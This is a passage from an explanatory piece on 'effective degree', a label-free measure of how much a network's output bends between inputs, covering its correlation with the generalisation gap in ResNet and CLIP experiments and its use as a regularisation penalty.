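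The highest recent correlation comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues' effective degree, which measures how much a network's output bends between data points. They move in a straight line from one input to another and fit a polynomial to the network's outputs along the way. The polynomial is a sum of standard curves of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the effective degree adds up the absolute values of their coefficients, each multiplied by its curve's degree. An output that stays constant along the path scores 0, one that rises evenly from 0 to 1 scores 0.5, and one that rises from 0 to 1 as the square of the distance scores 0.75. The network's score is the average over many pairs of inputs, and it requires no labels.

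Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 settings and three random seeds for each. The effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap, here the training accuracy minus the test accuracy, and sharpness correlated less well. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated because they report the best result among the variants of each measure. In a second experiment, they used versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among the models fine-tuned with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the effective degree still correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively. They had to analyse each fine-tuning recipe separately because the recipe shifted both the gap and the scale of the measures.

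They also added the effective degree to the training loss as a penalty, which raised the test accuracy of a small transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, and that of a larger one on ImageNet from 71.4% to 72.8%. This intervention is better evidence that simplicity contributes to generalisation than any plot of test error against a measure, but nobody seems to have tried it with m. The penalty can still fail when the simplest features are easy to exploit but do not carry over to new conditions, because a simple function that relies on them is biased.
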